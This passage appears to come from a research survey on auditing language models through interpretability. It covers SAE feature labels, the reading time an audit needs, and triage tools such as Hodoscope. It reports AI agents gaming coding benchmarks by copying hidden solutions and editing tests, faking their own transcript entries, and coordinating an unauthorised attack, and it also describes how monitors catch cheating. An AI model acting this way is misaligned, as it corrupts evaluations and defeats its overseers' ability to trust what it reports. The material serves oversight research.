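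Tian and colleagues applied the sensitivity test to a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Human annotators then compared new passages with the original examples, without knowing whether each passage had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate it as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features and not from the test.

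So only about 6% of the features that looked clear had serious gaps. But average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't activate on algebra because the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. The study excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens. This rule and a second filter removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature dictionaries, including all the rarest, so the sensitivity of the removed features is unknown.

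### What a feature makes the model do

A feature can respond to one topic and make the model write about another. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition. When they strengthened it, the model became more likely to write about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good label alone.

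The researchers tested each label against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated text while strengthening the feature, and did the same separately for two random features. They then asked a judge which of the three sets of text matched the label. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

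They also wrote labels in two main ways. The usual method bases a label on passages that activate the feature. An output-centred method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into next-token scores, then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Labels based on activating passages generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For one group of Gemma 2 features, these labels passed 49% of the output tests, while the output-centred labels passed 57%. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

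Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two labels for 100 features where both labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, for another 23 the output-centred label was a more general version of the other, and for 13 they had no clear relation. Someone who saw only one label for any of those 13 features would have had good evidence for it but would have missed what the other label described.

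Some features can't be labelled from the passages that activate them. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The language model writing the label found no pattern until it was given the tokens that the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself". An accurate label is "promotes gendered pronouns".

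Other features may not have a word-like meaning on either side. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features that affect attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens to draw on. They identified these features from the model's weights, switched them off one at a time, and compared the effects with those of switching off similar features without this role. Some features change what a token searches for in the earlier text. Removing one of these disturbed the next layer's attention at least 43 times as much as removing its counterpart, taking the median in each test. A reviewer who assumed that every feature stands for a concept might well invent one for such a feature.

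A label that predicts a neuron's activation well may not predict the effect of intervening on that neuron. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". While the model processed the prompt, they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carried the year, as its label implied, the model should have answered 2001. On most of their tasks, neurons selected by label did about as well as neurons selected at random. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words did much better.

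This is partly because the study examined single neurons, and models spread concepts over many of them. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer. The gap between activation and effect remains with SAE features, which are supposed to solve this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares activation-based scores with the measured effects of steering. The score and the effect had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of the highest-scoring features, depending on the setting. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes that some features carry the same information in every context, while others only keep the same function, like a pointer in a computer program. A label that names a concept would suit the first kind much better.

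Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, whose label didn't match the effect of strengthening it. The feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model explained that it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. With the feature strengthened to the highest setting, none did. At half that strength, the model spoke in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The researchers then screened the 50 top-ranked features in the same model and found no other coherent switch of this kind, because steering strong enough to change the style had already degraded the text. They therefore can't say how common such switches are.

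Their second experiment combined this feature with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre with any one of the three suppressed. With all three suppressed at once, it wrote sentences with placeholders in place of the ingredients and tools. None of the labels suggests a connection to recipes, and testing one feature at a time could not have shown their combined effect.

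Some activation-based labels do predict effects. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the "code error" feature, Claude 3 Sonnet reported an error in a correct program, and when they made the feature strongly negative, the model ignored a real error. But they had looked for this feature among those active on code, where correctness is easy to define precisely. Labels for vaguer concepts may predict effects less reliably, and any label meant as a causal claim still needs a causal test.

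### Which feature a label picks out

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the five features most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" include one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for the names of specific bridges. "Bridge" would be a true label for any of these, so a reader couldn't tell from it which feature the reviewer had examined.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens among 722 features from Gemma 2 and Pythia that experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features. Notes in the data show that these features weren't interchangeable, since some were active in algebra or scientific writing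 and others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

McCann expresses the loss in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits. If a label *a* belongs to $n_a$ features, someone who has read it still needs log₂ $n_a$ bits to find the right one. This is zero for a unique label and 6.66 bits for "plural nouns". The average over all the features is

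$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The remaining 2.85 bits equal a choice among about seven features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of those remaining bits, roughly a third. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has $2^{25}$ entries, a label would have to supply 25 bits to identify a feature. The labels in McCann's data average three words.

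The 82.1% figure is probably higher than it would be for features in general. The 15 most common labels all concern grammar, which suggests that the experts labelled many closely related features. McCann notes that this concentration is greater for Gemma 2, whose labels supply 62% of the necessary information, compared with 81% for Pythia. Some sharing may also be harmless, because a model can represent one concept at several layers. However, the experts had plenty of time and data for each feature, and McCann expects language models to reuse labels at least as often. McCann did not test this, because the study only reanalysed the experts' existing labels.

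Common scoring methods, such as detection and fuzzing, can't reveal shared labels. They check whether a label predicts one feature's activity, so two features with the same label and the same activity on the test texts must get the same score. McCann's proposed discrimination score instead compares each feature *f* with *k* others that tend to be active on the same texts. For each such neighbour *g*, the procedure draws one text *t*⁺ on which *f* is active and *g* is silent, and another text *t*⁻ on which the reverse is true. A judge reads the label of *f* and estimates how likely *f* is to be active on each text, which gives *J*(*t*⁺) and *J*(*t*⁻). The score is the proportion of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

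$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

If both features respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" won't help the judge choose between the texts, and the score will be about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" could score close to 1 if only *f* responds more strongly in algebra. McCann has not yet run the procedure, but estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary score. EleutherAI tried a related idea in 2024, taking counterexamples from features with similar directions, but didn't fully account for features that are active together.

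In an audit, a finding about one feature may not apply to another with the same label. If a dictionary has 40 features labelled "deception" and a reviewer finds that one of them responds only to spy novels, the reviewer still needs to check the other 39.

### Description and verdict

A label can pass all these tests and still not show whether the behaviour is harmful. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. The feature is active on discussions of backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, so "backdoors and hidden devices" seems an accurate label. But a model might use this feature both to explain to a security team how backdoors work and to plant one in a customer's code. Templeton and colleagues think the existence of such features at least gives researchers a reason to study when they are active.

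An alarming label can describe something useful. A model may need a feature that detects harmful requests in order to refuse them, so removing it could make the model less safe. A label can also be accurate but sound harmless, as "validates the user's feelings" would have been for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Validation can be kind or dangerous depending on what the user has just said, so a reviewer would have had to read whole conversations to judge it.

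## How much people would have to read, and how the reading is reduced

Checking 40 features labelled "deception" would be tedious but manageable. Some researchers have hoped to label every feature in a model, because a complete list could show what the model lacks as well as what it contains. That would take far more hours than any team has, so researchers use triage to decide which candidates people read.

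### The case for labelling everything

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic made this case in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks store more features than they have neurons. They wanted reason to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. Ordinary testing can't provide this because it covers only the prompts someone tries. A researcher with a list of every feature could make claims about all of them at once. The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", safety problems nobody has thought to look for.

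Researchers call this aim enumerative safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes it as an ambitious dream of explaining a model through a complete list of its features, and so guaranteeing that it won't behave dangerously. Chris Olah of Anthropic was just as cautious in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), calling the idea vague and highly speculative. In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

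1. The dictionary contains a feature for every behaviour the model could show.
2. Every feature has a correct label.
3. No label describes a dangerous behaviour.
4. Therefore, the model will not behave dangerously.

Nobody has a complete dictionary, and Anthropic considered one too expensive to build with its 2024 methods. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people of modest prominence, including several of the paper's own authors, whose names probably occur less than once in a million tokens. If every such person has a feature, a complete dictionary would be enormous.

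More computing power would help with the size of the catalogue, but it would not answer the objection in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A large enough catalogue fully describes a model only if the model computes entirely with features and each feature has a single meaning that people can understand. The essay points out that a model could compute entirely with features even if many of them match no human concept. The attention features that Liu and Deng found may be examples. Reviewers could list such features but could not label them usefully.

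Labelling must also be accurate, because a single mistake can hide a dangerous feature. Suppose a dictionary has ten dangerous features and reviewers mislabel 5% of features at random. The chance that all ten are labelled correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of missing at least one. If a second person reads every feature, and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both mislabel the same dangerous feature falls to about 2.5%. But this doubles the reading, and two people with similar expectations may well make the same mistakes.

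The weakest part of the argument is the requirement that no label describe a dangerous behaviour, because no capable model would meet it. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature for backdoors. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model which represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. They suggest that a researcher might instead show that the features for deception play no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a calculation. This is a better claim, but someone would have to examine connections as well as features to support it, and a dictionary of 262,144 features has about 34 billion possible pairs.

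Features with harmless labels might also produce a harmful behaviour when combined. A list that describes each feature separately does not show such combinations, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment with recipes illustrates.

A complete list therefore wouldn't show that a model is safe. It could still bring an unexpected behaviour to someone's attention.

### Reading time

If we assume that a reviewer needs five minutes to read a feature's examples and write a label, *N* features take *N*/12 hours. Five minutes is probably too short for a label as carefully tested as "code error". A full-time reviewer works about 2,000 hours a year.

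| What people would label | Features | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary of 2¹⁸ features | 262,144 | 21,800 | 11 |
| One such dictionary for each of 32 layers | 8.4 million | 699,000 | 350 |
| Live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary | 11.7 million | 975,000 | 490 |
| All entries in that dictionary | 34 million | 2.8 million | 1,400 |

A company could staff eleven working years of reading for an important model, since 22 people could finish it in six months. Staffing 490 working years would be difficult, and faster reading wouldn't help much. At one minute per feature, reading the live features in Claude 3 Sonnet would still take almost 100 working years, and those features come from only one layer of a model released in 2024.

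The work might be worthwhile if people had to do it only once. Olah hopes that different models learn many of the same features, in which case work on one model would carry over to the next. Some evidence from image models supports this. But even two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so a team might have to start again with each new SAE.

People have read far fewer features than this in published studies. Wang and colleagues interpreted one feature in 210,000, and Vetter and colleagues sorted at most 0.3% of each dictionary by hand. The 722 expert labels that McCann analysed would take about 60 hours at five minutes each. Conclusions about a dictionary therefore usually rest on a tiny, selected part of it. None of these teams was trying to read everything, so the figures don't measure what a determined effort could achieve.

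### Many candidates with one effect

There can be far more candidates than behaviours. Mack often kept his steering vectors perpendicular to make them more varied, but a 2024 project described in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* showed that perpendicular vectors can have nearly the same effect.

The researcher began with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model, answer in Python code. When asked how to build a bomb, the model defined a Python class called "Bomb". The researcher then used a program to search repeatedly for other vectors that produced the same average activations eight layers later, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the original and to all those already found. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to each other. More than 800 of the vectors found made the model write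 code. The 893rd produced what looked like JavaScript, and most of those after about the 1,030th made the model refuse the request or comply in plain English.

The researcher also compared the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original. The difference stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 800 vectors would take 67 hours and find the same behaviour each time.

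It isn't clear what these vectors are. The model may store a common concept like code in several ways, so that it can use whichever interferes least with other active concepts, but the researcher doubts that this would require 800 versions. The vectors may instead be artificial inputs that happen to push later layers into the right state. This would fit with the fact that they were much longer than the original vector and had no effect when the researcher shortened them to its length. The average of the first 20 also failed to produce code. However, the vectors worked on other prompts, and the same procedure found far fewer close copies of a vector that made the model speak as an alien species. That difference is hard to explain if the search could manufacture copies of anything.

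The program was searching for copies, so the 800 it found is not an estimate of how many an ordinary search returns. But ordinary searches also return copies. In Mack's study of refusals, nearly half of the vectors appeared to have the same effect.

This makes duplicates difficult to remove automatically. A program that discards vectors pointing in similar directions would keep all 800, because no two of them do. Comparing their effects works better, but two vectors that match on one prompt may differ on another, and the researcher's comparison used a single token position in the bomb prompt. To be confident that two candidates are duplicates, someone would have to compare their effects on many prompts, which takes computing time but not reading time.

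### Grouping and ranking

Candidates that aren't duplicates may still be related. Olah's main hope for dealing with too many features is that they form families whose members all fit one description with a few variables. Anthropic had earlier found neurons that seemed to represent a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 50 tokens in each of 20 languages, a reviewer who recognised the pattern could describe 1,000 features with one phrase. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand without reading every entry because it has a structure.

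Grouping features saves time only if the reviewer can trust that the unread features in a group resemble the ones already read. Grouping McCann's 101 "plural nouns" features would save about eight hours and hide only harmless differences. But a reviewer could just as easily overlook an unusual feature in a group with a dull label.

Ranking leaves the candidates separate but puts some of them first. *SAFER* (2025) applies this to a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training. The researchers used pairs of responses in which one was preferred on safety grounds, and measured how much each SAE feature's activity differed between the two. They selected the features with the largest differences, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety based on the feature's interpretation, and kept only those with the top score of five. This leaves a short list to read, but the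 reader won't see features whose activity differed only slightly or that GPT-4o rated below five.

Ranking is safer the more closely the score tracks what the reviewer cares about. Wang and colleagues ranked by effect under steering, which is fairly direct evidence about behaviour. Vetter and colleagues ranked by the size of a feature's shift, which did not correlate with that effect, so the features just below their cut-off might have been equally useful to read. Ranking also gives up the reason for labelling everything, since a team that reads only the top 1% of a list can't say what the other 99% contains.

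### Comparing groups of actions

Another way to rank candidates is to compare two models, or one model under two conditions, and read what differs. This requires no list of bad behaviours, but it assumes that bad behaviour is more common in one model or condition than in the other.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan built a tool on this principle at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper, *Hodoscope* (2026), applies it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. A transcript is the log of an agent's work, including its reasoning, each action and the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that it increasingly studies transcripts as well as success rates, partly to catch problems that would undermine its claims about what a model can do. But transcripts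 are long, and a single evaluation can produce thousands of them.

Hodoscope splits transcripts into individual actions and processes them in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each action without the details of the particular task. Two agents looking for a function in different programs would both get something like "search for relevant function definition".
2. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
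3. A program called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together.
4. Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the other groups' average density.

To estimate density, the tool places a small smooth bump at each action and adds the bumps up. If $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group *g* at point *p*, and there are *K* groups, the difference is

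$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

Suppose three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point. The difference between the first model's density and the average of the other two is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the first model's map shows a red patch there. A reviewer can click on a few points in the patch, read the actions and decide whether they are a problem.

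The tool can also produce a reading list. It starts with the action where the density difference is greatest, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(i) = w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot \min_{j \in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the action's position on the map and *S* is the set of actions already on the list. The function *w* converts the density difference into a weight between 0 and 1. The other factor is the distance to the nearest action already chosen, and it prevents the list from filling up with near-copies from one patch.

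Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. On Commit0, they compared all the available models. On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can't be solved honestly, they compared GPT-5's actions with its actions on ordinary tasks. On SWE-bench, they compared iQuest-Coder with four other models, because its first evaluation had accidentally given it access to the correct solutions. They measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching one that was clearly cheating. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a different random half of the data.

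| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without density weights | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. It worked about as well with older and cheaper models for the summaries and embeddings. Standard outlier detection did much worse on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its settings. They suggest that outlier detection can't distinguish an isolated oddity from an action that one model repeats often.

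Comparing groups is the method's central idea, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reading the densest parts of one model's map, without comparing it to any other model, worked almost as well. The ImpossibleBench result without comparison also varied widely between runs, with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 72. The evidence that comparison itself reduces reading is therefore weaker than the headline figures imply.

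The test also makes the reviewer's job easier than it would be in practice. It measures reading only within the group that contains the cheating, whereas someone with ten models to check wouldn't know which map to start with. It also counts a hit when an action matches a fixed rule, such as editing a test file, which assumes that the reviewer recognises cheating on sight. That isn't always easy, since a language model acting as judge classified one of the SWE-bench exploits as routine.

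The Commit0 result is more convincing because nobody knew about the problem beforehand. In this benchmark, an agent has to rewrite code that has been removed from a program. Hodoscope's map showed that MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, made unusually frequent use of commands for browsing a program's history. The benchmark's creators had left the original code in that history, and the model was finding and copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost between 12 and 13 percentage points.

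The fall in MiniMax-M2.5's score confirms the finding without relying on anyone's reading of the transcripts. The smaller drops are weaker evidence. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks and that the models with smaller drops each completed two fewer.

Someone reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have found the copying after about six. The flaw apparently survived because nobody was reading that model's actions with this question in mind, so a shortage of reading hours can't fully explain it. Hodoscope's main contribution here may have been to give someone a reason to look. The researchers spent less than ten minutes reviewing each benchmark and read no more than 12 actions on any of them.

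Once someone has found a behaviour this way, automatic monitors can look for it. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench and added them to the instructions for four judge models, which were already looking for cheating. They measured each judge by the probability that it would rate a random cheating transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one. The examples raised this probability from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1. They barely changed it for GPT-5.4-nano, which stayed at 0.91, and lowered it from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini.

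The damage to GPT-5.4-mini was worse in practical terms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues think the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own broader reasoning. Both weaker judges remained far behind GPT-5.4-mini even with the examples, so a team with access to a strong judge would have done better to leave the examples out.

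Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison, because subtraction removes the signal if every model cheats in the same way equally often. A behaviour that occurs in only one or two transcripts may also not form a visible patch.

### Comparing model versions

Researchers can make the same kind of comparison with an SAE. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do this without access to the internals of the models they compare. They feed each model's responses to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which features in the reader's SAE are active. If $p_i(M)$ is the share of model *M*'s responses in which feature *i* is active, the difference between a model *A* and several others is

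$$D_i = p_i(A) - \max_{B \neq A}\, p_i(B)$$

A feature therefore ranks highly only if *A*'s responses activate it more often than those of every other model. The reader's dictionary has 61,521 labelled features, which would take people about 5,100 hours to label at five minutes each, but the researchers reused existing machine-written labels. For each comparison, one language model rewrote the labels of the 200 top-ranked features, and another turned these into at most ten statements about the most significant differences. A judge then checked each statement against the responses. A person using the method reads these statements instead of thousands of responses.

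Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 prompts and found that it clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash showed structured thinking on coding problems 19 points more often when told that it was being evaluated, and that successive OpenAI models gave increasingly nuanced responses that acknowledged trade-offs. None of these findings is alarming, though safety researchers would want to know about a change in behaviour under evaluation.

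To check the method, the researchers compared sets of text with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for responses written in different tones. The method also found larger differences than language models that compared the responses directly, and using those models cost two to eight times as much.

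Missing features limit its use in a safety audit. The dictionary originally had 65,536 entries, and Jiang and colleagues think some are missing because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, had removed many harmful features. An auditor would want those features, and a difference between two models can't appear in the results if the feature for it is gone.

The ranking also uses the difference in frequency rather than the ratio. Such a comparison between versions might be expected to reveal the 175% rise in the use of "goblin" by OpenAI's models. But if that rise had taken the word from 0.1% of responses to 0.275%, the difference would have been only 0.175 percentage points, and Grok-4's invitations to interact would have ranked far above it. Ranking by ratio would move "goblin" up, but it would also move up a great many features that happened to be active in three responses instead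 of one.

### Dividing the reading between people and models

When there is too much text, people can't read even the parts that triage selects. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

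There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, they would contain roughly a billion words, which would take 65,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working 16 hours a day for six days have 288 hours between them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They ran twelve sweeps over all the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each sweep, the model listed the relevant moments, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the top-rated moments and a random sample of the rest, looked up the context and wrote reports. The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with selected parts of transcripts.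 Analysis agents had picked most of these parts, but some came from OpenAI's researchers and some were random.

This arrangement moved the bottleneck to reading the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. They read the analysis from a fourth sweep only quickly.

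The sweeps were also supervised searches, since each began with a description of what to find. An early sweep for deception missed agents that were faking entries in their own transcripts, making it appear that they had run a different command. The investigators learned of this while following up that sweep's results, and then wrote a sweep for transcript tampering. Further analysis of the new sweep's results uncovered at least 96 successful cases. They also asked an agent to search for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it found some examples of conflict between agents.

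METR reports that delegating so much to AI agents led to errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation by hand in the time available. In 2023, Olah had worried about relying on AI to audit AI, and suggested a compromise in which AI sped up the work and people verified the important parts. METR's investigators checked what they could, but mostly depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the important parts.

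## Bias in what reviewers notice, name and approve

Triage determines which candidates people read, but the findings also depend on how reviewers judge them. Researchers may publish only the candidates that made sense to them, or trust a pattern that appears in just one body of text. Reviewers may describe a candidate with a familiar word that doesn't quite fit, or approve a label that doesn't help anyone predict what the model does. These biases have different causes, and more reading time alone would not remove them.

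### Selection

Researchers with room for ten examples usually show ten they understood. Mack reported that his four interesting vectors came from a set of 32, so readers could see that most of the set was uninteresting. If a paper gives no total, readers can't tell what a typical candidate looks like.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives some idea of how much selection can matter. Crowdworkers rated the interpretability of SAE features from 0 to 100, and randomly drawn features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest effect on a grammar task averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest effect on a task about short biographies averaged 81.5. The researchers chose these features for their effect rather than their clarity, yet someone who saw only the biography features would greatly overestimate how interpretable the dictionary's features are. Choosing features for clarity would presumably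 widen the gap.

The obvious remedy is to draw candidates at random and report how many the reviewers couldn't make sense of. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 random features from one model and seven raters judged 192 from another. With one accidental exception, the raters didn't know which part of the model or which sparse autoencoder (SAE) a feature came from, so they couldn't favour the new design. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs and found three competing designs about equally interpretable.

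A sample of 30 features gives only a rough estimate of the share that are interpretable in any one dictionary. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors inspected 30 random features per SAE. If they found 24 interpretable, the true share could easily be anywhere from 66% to 94%. They also left dead features out of the total. They expected both to see patterns that weren't there and to miss abstract ones that were.

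A random sample also depends on the pool researchers draw it from. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, is unusually open about this. Its 150 features came from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency. The researchers had first compared the most and least stable features in a higher band and found no difference, but almost nothing in that band was clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a link between stability and interpretability, though part of it came from amino acid features, which were stable and interpretable by construction. Someone who saw only the final sample would not know how much the result depended on the choice of band.

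### Misleading examples

Even a randomly drawn feature can mislead a reviewer who reads only the passages that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) documents this in an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggested a clear label that contradicted the labels suggested by the other two.

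To see how common this was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in the model's activations, and others contained sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | The two disagreed |
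|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The strength of a pattern as evidence for a neuron depends on how much more often neurons produce one than random directions do:

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{neuron})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{random direction})} = \frac{0.80}{0.82} \approx 0.98$$

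A ratio of 1 means that the pattern is no evidence that the neuron stands for anything. The patterns were still real properties of the sentences, since the annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to the geometry of BERT's activations. The model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Different bodies of text occupy different regions, so these neighbours differ from one body of text to another. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four bodies of text.

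Some directions did keep a consistent meaning. Within a single body of text, 23% to 30% of the tested pairs of one neuron and one common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent along the neuron's direction. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the same steady trend in all four bodies of text, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

SAEs are supposed to find directions with a single meaning, which might make the problem less severe. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models, with about 250 features in each experiment. One language model labelled each feature from a set of examples, and another tested how well the label predicted the feature's activity. The researchers then repeated the process with examples from other bodies of text, and with new random examples from the original one.

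Average scores barely changed. On the smaller model, one of the four scores averaged between 0.655 and 0.688 for every body of text. But the scores of individual features changed a lot. When the researchers redrew only the examples, stable differences between features accounted for 18% of the variation in that score on the smaller model and 7% on the larger. On three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

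The labels stayed similar in wording, unlike the three contradictory meanings of neuron 221. But a feature can still look clear with one set of examples and muddled with the next, so a researcher who prints the ten clearest features from one draw may be selecting lucky examples as well as good features.

A label can also be less reliable in another language. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labelled features from Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has two alphabets that convert exactly into each other, so Karne could change the script without changing a word. Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described a subject. These features missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, and up to 1.35 times as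 often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound, because the features were selected to respond to the original English. But the labels did not indicate any such gap, so an auditor relying on a "deception" feature could miss deception in Serbian.

A better model may not help much either. Jiang and colleagues compared labelled features from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as classifiers of text. The larger model's features did better on text that resembled the chats used for training and labelling, but about the same on other text.

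The remedy is to read examples from several sources, which multiplies the work. With four bodies of text, the eleven working years needed to read examples for a dictionary of 262,144 features become 44. van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers at least repeat the test with fresh random examples, and report where the examples came from and how many draws they made.

### Vocabulary and expectation

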